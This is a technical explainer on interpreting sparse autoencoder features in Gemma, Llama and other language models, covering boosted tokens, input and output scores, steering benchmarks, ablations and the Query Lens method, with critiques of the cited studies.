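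The list of following tokens is useful, but it comes from the activating passages, so it shows what came next in the text whether or not the feature contributed to the model's prediction. If the boosted tokens also include "8", the weights also support the label.

A second explainer, Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the model passages and logit weights and asks for a short label, with few instructions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which the explainer saw activating passages and VocabProj's tokens. For Gemma-2's residual-stream features, adding the tokens to the passages raised the input score from 56.6 to 66.9, but the output score only from 49.2 to 52.0, below the 56.5 that VocabProj scored alone. Seeing both views therefore mainly improved the account of what turns a feature on, and it lost some of what the tokens revealed about the feature's effects.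 Neuronpedia uses different prompts and models, so its labels may not have the same weakness.

This second explainer, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, produced the "cause and effect" label for the Llama-3.3-70B feature that boosts " resulting". The label is broad enough to fit both views but doesn't distinguish between them. The feature might activate just after a stated cause and help the model continue with the consequence. A label with both details would be easier to prove wrong, because researchers could test separately whether stated causes activate the feature and whether steering with it adds consequences.

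## A "primary" feature and a "hair" feature: when boosted tokens predict steering

Steering two features can have very different effects even when their boosted tokens are equally clear. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two such features from Gemma-2 models. The top five boosted tokens are all spellings of "primary" for feature 9508 in layer 8 and all forms of "hair" for feature 8827 in layer 22.

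The researchers steered with each feature while the model continued the words "She saw a". Weak steering had no visible effect, and both texts described a woman dressed in black. At a moderate strength, the hair feature produced a fluent sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was "a mess". The primary feature never produced a sentence about anything primary. At high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read the word "primary" and had to continue it. (The hair feature also broke down at high strength, but into repetitions of "hair".)

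The likely reason is that the many layers after layer 8 respond to the feature's vector as they would to the word "primary", by predicting what usually follows it. This indirect effect outweighs the small direct boost to "primary". The feature's boosted tokens match the word it detects, which is common in early layers of models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma-2.

### Two scores

Arad and colleagues measured this difference with two scores, both using a feature's 20 most boosted tokens. For the input score, they took 20 to 100 activating passages per feature from Neuronpedia and noted the token with the highest activation in each.

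input score = noted tokens that are among the 20 boosted tokens / all noted tokens

If a feature's activation peaks on " primary", " Primary", " primary", " elementary" and " primary" in five passages, and only " elementary" is missing from the list, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Feature 9508 scores 0.82. The hair feature scores 0, so its activations peak on tokens outside its list. It may activate on words that tend to come before "hair", like the "say 8" feature in the previous section.

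For the output score, the researchers ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without steering. The steering was very strong, adding ten times the activation of the most active feature. In each run they found the boosted token that the model ranked highest as the next token, and calculated

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P with steering − P without steering

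Suppose that without steering, the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens is 5,000th in a vocabulary of 256,000 and has a probability of 0.00001. P is then about 0.00001. If steering moves one of the 20 to first place and raises its probability to 0.6, P and the output score are both 0.6.

The rank hardly matters in practice. A token with a probability of 1 per cent can't rank below 100th, because the probabilities of 100 such tokens already add up to 1, so the bracket is at least 0.9996. The output score is therefore almost exactly the probability of the most likely of the 20 tokens under very strong steering. The score is 0.81 for the hair feature and 0.000005 for the primary feature.

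### How the scores change with depth

The researchers sampled 100 features from the residual-stream SAE at every layer, for a total of 2,600 in Gemma-2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B. In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between mostly scored low on both, so their boosted tokens matched neither the tokens that activated them nor the text the model produced when steered with them.

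The input score counts only exact token matches, so a feature can score low even when its inputs and outputs are related. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares meanings instead, using 215 features from five layers of Gemma-2 2B that had reliable descriptions of both inputs and outputs. The two meanings were the same for only 29.3 per cent of these features, different but clearly connected for 63.7 per cent, and without apparent connection for the remaining 7 per cent. One feature in the connected group responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai, which would give it a low input score. A layer 0 feature in the last group responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". These categories involve judgement, and two researchers who independently labelled the relation for 40 features agreed on 70 per cent of them.

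### Features that score high on both

Few features in Arad and colleagues' sample had both high input scores and high output scores. Steering with those that did often produced a word that commonly follows the top boosted token, rather than the token itself. Feature 6820 in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B mostly boosts forms of "contact", but steering with it produced "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses". Steering with a feature whose top boosted tokens are forms of "mission" produced "statement", and steering with one for "long" produced "term".

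These features got output scores of 0.2 to 0.35 because the word that appeared in each case was also among the 20 boosted tokens, though further down. "Lenses" counts fully toward the score, even though it isn't what someone would want if they picked the feature to make the model write about contact.

To see whether this was general, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each feature's top boosted token and the tokens it produced. PMI is the logarithm of how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance. It was clearly higher for features with input scores of at least 0.1, whatever their output scores. For features with only a high output score, PMI was negative on average, since these features tend to produce the top token itself, and a word seldom follows itself. The comparison covers only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but it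 suggests checking a feature's input score even when its output score is high.

### Steering with the best-scoring features

If the output score identifies features that steer well, removing low-scoring features should improve the average result. Arad and colleagues generated up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings. They defined generation success as the average number of boosted tokens per text. For each feature, they chose the steering strength with the best ratio of success to perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. They excluded strengths with a success above 3 because the texts tended to be incoherent.

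Without any filter, the average success was 0.5 to 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average by about 0.4. The average reached 1.1 to 1.4 with a threshold of 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

A good part of this gain comes from avoiding early layers, since features from the later layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. Filtering within the later layers raised the average further, to between 1.1 and 1.4.

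The experiment is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define the output score, determine what counts as success and help set the steering strength. A feature that boosted 20 meaningless fragments would count as a success if it filled the text with them. The experiment does show that a single next-token prediction under extreme steering helps predict which features will produce their boosted tokens in longer texts at moderate strengths. It does not show whether those texts express a concept that someone wanted.

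### A more independent check

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, comes closer to measuring this. It pairs each feature with a written concept, and the model follows ordinary instructions while the feature steers it. A language model then gives each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean:

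score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples. Steered with an alcohol feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added advice to drink responsibly. This response scored 1 for fluency and 2 for both the concept and the instruction, so its overall score was 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5. Steered with a China feature, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall score was 0.

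Arad and colleagues tested their filter on 1,000 concept-feature pairs from layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. The last five rows below are Wu and colleagues' earlier results. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples of the concept, ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from labelled examples, and difference in means subtracts the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it.

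| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE features, as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
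| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

With the strictest filter, SAE features come close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31. Asking the model to include the concept still works about twice as well.

The paper describes a two- to threefold improvement of its filtered results over the scores that Wu and colleagues first reported. Its unfiltered scores were also much higher than theirs, perhaps because it used different instructions and a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o mini). The strictest filter improved on the paper's own unfiltered scores by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31. The LoRA and prompting scores also come from the original judge, so small gaps between them and the filtered scores are weak evidence that one method is better.

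The AxBench scores also depend partly on the boosted tokens, because Arad and colleagues again used those tokens to choose each feature's steering strength, this time on five of the ten instructions for each concept. For a feature like the "primary" one, which rarely produces its boosted tokens, this rule is a poor guide to the best strength. Some of the low-scoring features might have done better with a different rule.

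### What happens to the other concepts

Each AxBench feature comes with a concept, so removing a feature also removes its concept from the average. The paper doesn't report how many concepts remain at each threshold. The averages for LoRA and prompting include every concept, including any that are hard to steer towards. A fairer comparison would score LoRA and prompting only on the concepts that remain.

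Losing concepts could cancel the benefit of filtering. If someone steers only towards the concepts that remain after filtering, each of the others should score about zero. At layer 20, the average over all concepts would then exceed the unfiltered 0.293 only if more than 54 per cent of them remained (0.293 divided by 0.546). At layer 31, more than 82 per cent would have to remain.

Liu and colleagues tested the output-score filter on 500 concepts at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2 2B, tracking the share of concepts it kept, and found no improvement. In their own filter, a language model predicts from a feature's input and output descriptions whether it will steer well. Averaged over different shares of concepts kept, this filter scored 30.5 per cent above the output-score filter and 23.2 per cent above no filter, which implies that the output-score filter scored about 6 per cent below no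 filter. Liu and colleagues point out that they also used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength, so their result does not refute the one for the 9B model.

If a concept's original feature doesn't steer towards it well, one can look for another feature that does. Gerlach's master's thesis, *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), first finds features that are characteristically active on examples of the concept. It then uses a language model to check whether their boosted tokens fit the concept, and builds the steering vector from the decoder directions of the chosen features. According to the project's web page (SAELogits, *Results*), this method scored 0.351 on 500 AxBench concepts at layer 31, compared with 0.140 for the original features. The steering vector included the original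 feature for only 31 of the 500 concepts.

Gerlach also prefers features whose boosted tokens have large logit weights. Two features seemed relevant to joy. One boosted words such as "appreciated", and its top tokens had an average logit weight of 18.3. The other boosted forms of "celebrate", with an average of 100.0. Steering with the "appreciated" feature made the text incoherent before any joy appeared, while steering with the "celebrate" feature produced a coherent, joyful story. This is only one pair of examples, but the result makes sense, because a feature with small logit weights needs stronger steering to have the same direct effect, and stronger steering disturbs the later layers more.

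Poor steering scores can also come from bad labels. AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of what activates each feature, so a feature that reliably promotes something other than what activates it will score badly. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features of Gemma-2 9B by matching their activations to the tags that users give their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and applied an output-score threshold of 0.001. On several of the sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA. Removing the threshold made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from the rest of their procedure. They kept at most 50 pairs of features and tags per site and considered only common tags, so this result also covers a limited range of concepts. The method did not work well on Llama-3.1 8B.

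### Interpretability is a weak guide to steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs with easily described features are better for steering. It compares 90 SAEs trained on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. It measures interpretability by how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it, and it measures steering with AxBench.

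Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and their usefulness for steering was 0.298. This is the share of SAE pairs that the two measures rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared among the least sparse.

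A weak link is unsurprising when the interpretability measure covers only inputs. The "primary" feature would score well on such a measure. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it can't show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE are better or worse for steering.

Wang and colleagues propose selecting features by their effect on "token confidence", without looking at which tokens they boost. For the k most likely next tokens, with probabilities p,

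confidence score = −(1/k) × sum of log p

The researchers calculate this score with and without steering and select the features that change it most in either direction. They interpret a lower score as a more confident prediction, but this can be wrong. If the top two probabilities go from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.98 and 0.01, the model becomes much more confident, yet the score for k = 2 rises from 0.95 to 2.31. Their selection uses only the size of the change, so the score can still measure how much a feature disturbs the prediction.

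| Selection | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-2.5 3B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score helped on all three models here, including the 2B model on which Liu and colleagues found no benefit. Token confidence did better still, by 41, 37 and 13 per cent, but these gains average 30 per cent, well short of the 52.52 per cent that the paper claims. The researchers also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which probably makes their method look better than it is.

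After selection, they found almost no correlation (−0.07) between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain in steering score. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. But a percentage gain depends heavily on the starting score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so the result does not show that interpretable features steer worse once selected.

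### Checking a steering vector for unwanted topics

The same calculation works for any direction in the residual stream, including steering vectors that don't come from an SAE. Gerlach used it on a direction for positive sentiment, computed as the difference in means between positive and negative Yelp reviews. Many Yelp reviews are about restaurants. The direction's boosted tokens included general praise such as "excellent" and "wonderful", but also "delicious" and "tasty".

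This revealed the bias before the model had generated any text, and the generated text confirmed it. Asked to describe a colour as a person, the steered model wrote about freshly baked bread and coffee. A letter to the writer's parents thanked them for "delicious home cooked meals". Gerlach then built a second vector from SAE features, leaving out those related to food. Its boosted tokens included "recommend" and "thanks" but no food words, and the new letter to the parents didn't mention meals. Some of the bias may remain, since a third sample, about a meaningful life, still included the phrase "some great ingredients". SAELogits describes this evidence as qualitative and doesn't report how often food appeared with either vector.

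*Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (2024) explains why running the original vector through an SAE can give a misleading picture of what it contains. Steering vectors differ from the activations that SAEs learn to reconstruct, and they can point away from a feature's direction, which would require a negative activation that SAEs don't allow. Multiplying the vector by the unembedding matrix avoids both problems, and the list of suppressed tokens shows the vector's negative side. But the result covers only the direct effect. For a vector added at an early layer, a list without food words would not rule out a restaurant bias, just as the "primary" feature's list gave no sign of "school".

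## How many features have readable boosted tokens in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1

The "primary" and "hair" features both have boosted tokens that are easy to read, but many features don't. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) checked the SAE features at every layer of Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B for readable boosted tokens. About a quarter of the Gemma features met the readability threshold, but that share depends heavily on the threshold chosen. In a model's early layers, a readable list may only repeat the latest input word.

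### Two lists for each feature

Liu and Deng made two token lists for each feature, using only the weights of the model and the SAE:

input score of token v = encoder direction · embedding vector of v

output score of token v = normalised decoder direction · unembedding vector of v

The tokens with the highest input scores should turn the feature on. The output scores are logit weights, so the tokens with the highest output scores are the boosted tokens. Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to the decoder direction as if the feature were the only thing in the residual stream. This makes the scores much larger than the feature's real contributions.

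### Three tests of a coherent list

The researchers tried 23 measures of coherence and kept three that correlated only moderately with one another. A list has to pass all three tests:

- Spelling similarity compares each pair of the top ten tokens. It equals 1 minus the number of single-letter edits that turn one token into the other, divided by the length of the longer token. "distrust" and "mistrust" differ in one letter out of eight, so they score 0.875.
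- Embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between the embedding vectors of the top ten tokens. It can recognise related words that look nothing alike.
- Entropy measures how evenly the scores are spread over the top 100 tokens, after a softmax over those 100. It is 0 if one token takes everything and 4.605 (the natural logarithm of 100) if all are equal. A list passes if its entropy is low.

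In layer 27 of Gemma-2 9B, one feature that passes the tests boosts "your" in English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean. Another boosts " cold", " ice" and " freezer". The tests check for a small group of related words, so a partition feature such as GPT-2's feature 4467, which boosts tokens without a leading space, would probably fail.

### The share depends on the pass mark

None of the three measures has a natural gap between coherent and incoherent lists. Liu and Deng therefore set each output cut-off at the median for one layer about two thirds of the way through each model, and applied the same cut-offs to all other layers. For the input lists, they used an early layer instead.

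Half the features at the chosen layer pass each of the three tests by construction. The share passing all three therefore cannot exceed 50 per cent, however readable the features are, and it would reach that limit only if the tests always agreed. If the tests were independent, an eighth of the features would pass all three.

The researchers also varied the cut-offs. Each cell below gives the average percentage of features per layer whose output lists passed, followed by the average percentage whose input lists passed. A higher percentile makes all three tests stricter.

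| Percentile used as cut-off | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50.4 / 48.8 | 50.5 / 44.9 | 33.4 / 12.5 |
| 40 | 32.3 / 32.2 | 33.7 / 30.8 | 25.8 / 10.1 |
| 50 (main result) | 24.0 / 24.7 | 25.6 / 25.2 | 20.8 / 8.9 |
| 60 | 17.9 / 13.3 | 18.9 / 17.3 | 15.4 / 7.2 |
| 75 | 9.9 / 2.7 | 10.0 / 4.5 | 6.9 / 3.2 |

Between a tenth and a half of Gemma's features could count as readable. The models are also hard to compare because each has its own cut-offs. The output entropy cut-off is about 0.6 for the Gemma models, which is less than the entropy of an even split between two tokens (0.69). For Llama it is 2.9, equivalent to an even split among 18 tokens.

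Some of the cut-offs are also very lenient. The spelling cut-off for Gemma-2 2B is 0.157, so even "planet" and "garden" pass, with a score of 0.167. The entropy cut-offs for the input lists are between 4.598 and 4.605, so a list can pass when its scores are almost equal. The entropy cut-offs are probably this high because the researchers did not normalise the encoder direction, which leaves the input scores small and close together.

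The trend in the share with depth is more reliable. When the researchers varied the cut-offs across the full range in the table, the ranking of layers by output pass rate hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the main result. The ranking by input pass rate was less stable, with a minimum correlation of 0.72.

### Tied and untied embeddings

In both Gemma models, the share of readable output lists is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The share of readable input lists follows a similar curve. In Llama, however, the output share starts near zero and climbs to over 50 per cent at the last layer, while the input share starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model.

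Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Gemma-2's tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both input and output, whereas Llama-3.1 has separate matrices. Suppose an early feature detects the token "cat", and its decoder direction is the embedding vector of "cat". In Gemma, the logit weight for "cat" is then the dot product of that vector with itself (ignoring the normalisation's gain). This is usually larger than its dot product with any other token's vector, so "cat" usually tops the list of boosted tokens, even though "cat" rarely follows "cat". In Llama, the logit weight is the dot product of two different vectors and could be close to zero.

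*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tokens' input and output vectors in untied versions of two other models, OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B. The average cosine similarity between a token's two vectors was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Rotating one matrix of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible raised the averages to 0.44 and 0.46. The two matrices therefore arrange tokens in partly similar ways, but in different coordinates.

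On this account, the left side of Gemma's U consists largely of features that represent the token the model has read, and the right side of features that predict the next one. The "primary" feature, in layer 8, belongs on the left. In Llama, the two groups appear in separate curves. Gemma's two curves are so alike partly because its features' encoder and decoder directions are similar, with an average cosine of about 0.8, but only about 0.55 in the early layers.

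Readable lists in early layers also don't mean that those layers are close to a prediction. Lopardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens, which learns a separate translation from each layer to the output, on tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. At the input layer, the lens's predictions were 9.2 bits from the model's final ones in the tied version and 7.0 bits in the untied version. They also found that a tied matrix resembles an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix, because the output side contributes much larger updates early in training.

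The explanation is plausible, but comparing Gemma with Llama can't isolate the effect of tying. The models have different tokenizers and training data, and their SAEs come from different collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768 features per layer. Running Liu and Deng's tests on the two versions of OLMo-1B would give a cleaner comparison.

### Checking the lists

To check the tests, Liu and Deng asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct whether the top five tokens of each sampled feature expressed one coherent meaning. The model's answers agreed with the tests for about 92 per cent of features. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

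The sample contained only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three. Agreement would probably have been lower on features with mixed results. The judge also found a coherent meaning in 14 per cent of the Gemma-2 9B output lists that had failed every test, so the tests miss some readable lists.

Coherent tokens may still have little to do with what a feature does, so the researchers ran ablations at eight layers of Gemma-2 9B and eight of Llama. At each layer, they took up to 100 features with readable boosted tokens and ran the model on the text that most activated each feature, cut off at the point of highest activation. They measured how much ablating the feature changed the logit of its top boosted token. For comparison, they ablated a feature that was active at the same position but had failed all three tests.

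The readable feature moved the logit more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for readable features and at most 0.13 for the others. A change of 0.8 multiplies the token's probability relative to that of an unaffected token by about 2.2, and a change of 7.1 multiplies it by about 1,200.

Several design choices favoured the readable features. Each was tested on the text that activated it most strongly, while its partner was probably active at a more ordinary level. The researchers matched the pairs by the length of their decoder directions, but ablation removes that direction multiplied by the activation. They also measured the effect on the logit of the readable feature's top token, which there was no particular reason to expect its partner to affect. The KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, a broader measure, also showed much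 larger effects for the readable features, but it doesn't correct for the difference in activation.

These ablations test only the output lists, because setting a feature to zero can't show which tokens activate it. For the input lists, Liu and Deng rely on the judge, but the tokens in a coherent list may not activate the feature. Golimblevskaia and colleagues checked this directly with WeightLens by running each candidate token through the model.

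### Single-token features on ordinary text

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran ablations that avoid some of these problems. They studied features tied to a single token, such as "Manhattan", and for the ablations selected those whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other's. They averaged the change in that token's logit over every position where the feature was active in 4,096 passages of web text. Their comparison features had activations within a factor of two of the selected features' activations.

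Ablating a single-token feature lowered its token's logit significantly more than ablating a comparison feature in 178 of 208 layers, across five models and seven sets of SAEs. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in the smallest of these models, Gemma-3-1B. The study's effects are therefore in the same direction as Liu and Deng's but much smaller, especially in Gemma.

| Model and layer | Liu and Deng: median change | Cho and colleagues: average drop |
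|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.012 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.209 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.403 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.988 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.414 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.108 |

The two columns cover different features, and Liu and Deng counted rises as well as falls, but a gap of more than a hundredfold at layer 5 suggests that ablations on a feature's best text are a poor guide to its usual effect. For single-token features across all layers of Gemma-2 9B, the median drop in the token's logit was only 0.0055, which changes the odds by about half a per cent. "Causally necessary" is a strong term for such a small effect. The token is also usually the one just read, which seldom comes next, so lowering its logit need not make the model's predictions worse.

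In Llama, the effects grow with depth in one column and shrink in the other. Tied embeddings may explain this too. Cho and colleagues selected features by their match with the input embedding, and in an untied model such a match has little to do with the output. The number of features they found in Llama also fell, from 328 in layer 1 to one in the last layer, much like Liu and Deng's input curve. In Gemma-2 9B, the number fell from 157 in layer 4 to 42 in layer 25, then rose to 141 in the last layer.

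A list of boosted tokens can miss much of a feature's effect. Almost no feature in Llama's early layers has a readable list, yet ablating a single-token feature in layer 1 lowered its token's logit by 1.8 on average. If the direct effect is as small as the untied matrices suggest, most of this drop must come through later layers.

Cho and colleagues conclude instead that a feature's causal role depends on which family of SAEs it comes from. There is good evidence for this within one model. In layer 22 of Gemma-2 2B, ablating the feature for "al" lowered that token's logit by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with another set of SAEs.

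Cho and colleagues' claim that Llama Scope features are redundant is less secure. They applied the logit lens at the ablated layer and found that the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 per cent of Llama Scope features, compared with 62 to 71 per cent of features in the Gemma-2 models. They concluded that other features compensate for the missing one. But the logit lens uses the output matrix, which in Llama is separate from the input embedding, so a direction that matches the input embedding may have little effect on the token's logit. Removing such a feature would then leave the token's rank almost unchanged even if nothing compensated for it. They used Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, so they can't separate the effect of the SAEs from that of untied embeddings.

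### Features that steer attention

A feature can also affect the model without promoting any particular token, by changing which positions the next layer attends to. An attention block has several heads. At each position, a head computes a query vector, which represents the kind of information to retrieve from other positions, and a key vector, which represents the kind of information available at that position. The better a query matches an earlier position's key, the more information the head copies from that position.

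Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices. For every pair of features, they calculated

attention score = (query vector of feature i · key vector of feature j) / √(length of the vectors)

where length means how many numbers each vector contains. They then applied a softmax over all possible keys. A feature counted as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention went to just ten keys. It counted as a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than 25 per cent of their attention on average.

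| Role | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query specialists | 39.5% | 53.8% | 9.8% |
| Key hubs | 2.9% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

These shares also depend on thresholds, and they come from an artificial setup in which all the SAE's features compete for attention at once, whereas only a few hundred might be active in real text. Llama's SAE has twice as many features per layer, which may be one reason its figures are lower. In the Gemma models, the counts rise and fall every two layers, matching Gemma-2's alternation between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama doesn't alternate in this way, and its counts don't show this pattern.

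Ablation supported both roles. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention at that position more than removing a matched feature did in 93 to 100 per cent of pairs. For key hubs, the figure was 88 to 98 per cent, but the effects were small. Removing a hub typically changed later positions' average attention to it by less than 0.3 percentage points. The researchers again used each feature's top-activating text, so the effects on ordinary text are probably even smaller.

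Features with readable tokens can also have attention roles. In the Gemma models and the later layers of Llama, features with readable lists had lower attention scores on average than the rest, but the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. In Llama's early layers, features with readable input lists could have higher scores than the rest, perhaps because attention has to carry information about earlier tokens to later positions. Liu and Deng don't report what share of the features without readable tokens have an attention role. They also looked only one layer ahead, so they would have missed a feature whose vector mainly influences attention several layers later.

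## Features whose boosted tokens look like noise: following effects through later layers

The top boosted tokens of feature 104194, from an SAE on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, have no obvious link to its label. On Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labels the feature "attributions and contributions in the text". Its top boosted tokens are "ypo", " Ful" and "nof", each at 0.06, followed by others such as "menus", "ija" and " agenda". The most suppressed tokens, including "686" (−0.08) and "umbs" (−0.07), are about as far from zero as the most boosted ones, as they would be for a random direction.

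Sixteen layers follow this one, and any of them could respond to the feature. Suppose a later layer detects from the feature's vector that the text is crediting someone, and adds a vector that raises the logit of " by". The feature would then affect the prediction even if its own vector barely overlapped with the unembedding vector of " by".

The logit weights can't show whether this happens. Feature 104194 may also do nothing. Its dashboard draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each and lists no known activations, so the basis for its label is unclear. But unreadable lists are common, since about four fifths of Llama-3.1-8B's features lack readable boosted tokens by Liu and Deng's main threshold. Some features work by steering attention, and others may promote tokens through later layers.

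### The full first-order effect

Suppose a feature's activation rises slightly, which adds a small vector δ to the residual stream. The next attention or feed-forward block takes the stream as its input, so its output changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the block's Jacobian, a matrix that contains the rate at which each output coordinate changes with each input coordinate. The block adds its output to the stream, so δ itself is still there afterwards. The total change is therefore

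δ + Jδ = (I + J)δ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later block multiplies the change by its own (I + J). For a feature with decoder direction d and n later blocks, this gives

change in logits per unit of activation = U (I + Jₙ) … (I + J₂)(I + J₁) d

where U is the unembedding matrix, with the final normalisation held fixed as before. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, derive this formula and use it to interpret SAE features. With two later blocks, the product expands to

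(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The identity term is the direct effect, and it is the only term that ordinary logit weights keep. J₁ and J₂ are the two blocks' responses to the feature, and J₂J₁ is the second block's response to what the first one added. For a feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, 32 blocks follow, so the full product has 2³² terms, or about 4.3 billion.

A program can start with the vector d, add the first block's response to it, pass the sum to the second block, and so on, without calculating these terms separately. This takes one pass through the later layers and never requires storing a whole Jacobian.

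### One later layer can reverse the list

An example model with a two-dimensional residual stream shows how much the missing terms can matter. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "primary" and (0, 1) for "school", and the feature's decoder direction is (1, 0.2). One later layer adds (−0.5, 1.5) to the stream for each unit of the stream's first coordinate.

| Effect per unit of activation | "primary" | "school" |
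|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Through the later layer | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The feature's top boosted token is "primary", but its total effect favours "school". Arad and colleagues saw much the same behaviour when they steered with their "primary" feature.

A real layer might respond only in some contexts. If this one responds only when the first coordinate is above a threshold, its Jacobian is zero below the threshold, and the feature's total effect there equals its direct effect. The total effect therefore depends on the text, unlike the logit weights. The formula is also accurate only for small changes, since a large increase in activation could push the coordinate across the threshold. Ablation and steering avoid this approximation because they run the later layers on the changed stream.

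### Query Lens

Lee and colleagues' method produces two lists for each feature. The output list ranks tokens by the formula above, evaluated on a sample of 32,768 tokens from the Pile. To build the input list, the method follows the encoder direction backward through the earlier layers to the token embeddings, and ranks tokens by how well substituting each one for the current token would move the stream in the direction that turns the feature on. The threshold in an SAE makes the derivative of the activation zero whenever the feature is off, so the researchers differentiate the value before the threshold.

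In their conference slides, Lee and colleagues give examples of both. One GPT-2 feature's input list contains "strong", "stronger" and "weak", and the feature is active in passages about the weak nuclear interaction and strong winds. A Gemma-3-1B feature's output list contains "cooks", "consumers", "students" and "designers". Steering with this feature produced sentences about rising student numbers and about children who are "not just consumers but creators".

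The researchers tested the lists on features from four small models, using the top 25 tokens from each list. The input score, which is similar to Arad and colleagues', is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the method's list. For the output score, they steered with the feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose furthest in the model's ranking. The output score is the share of those 25 tokens that are on the method's list.

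Each cell shows the input score and then the output score, both as percentages. TokenChange, the clamping method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, holds the activation at 10 here.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-3-270M | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit weights | 11.7 / 12.6 | 2.1 / 6.1 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.3 |
| Tuned lens | 8.2 / 12.0 | 2.2 / 5.4 | 1.0 / 7.8 | 3.6 / 8.1 |
| TokenChange | 31.4 / 12.7 | 10.1 / 9.7 | 9.3 / 8.4 | 14.2 / 8.9 |
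| Query Lens, input list | 39.3 / 2.0 | 21.8 / 1.4 | 14.1 / 1.5 | 21.7 / 0.6 |
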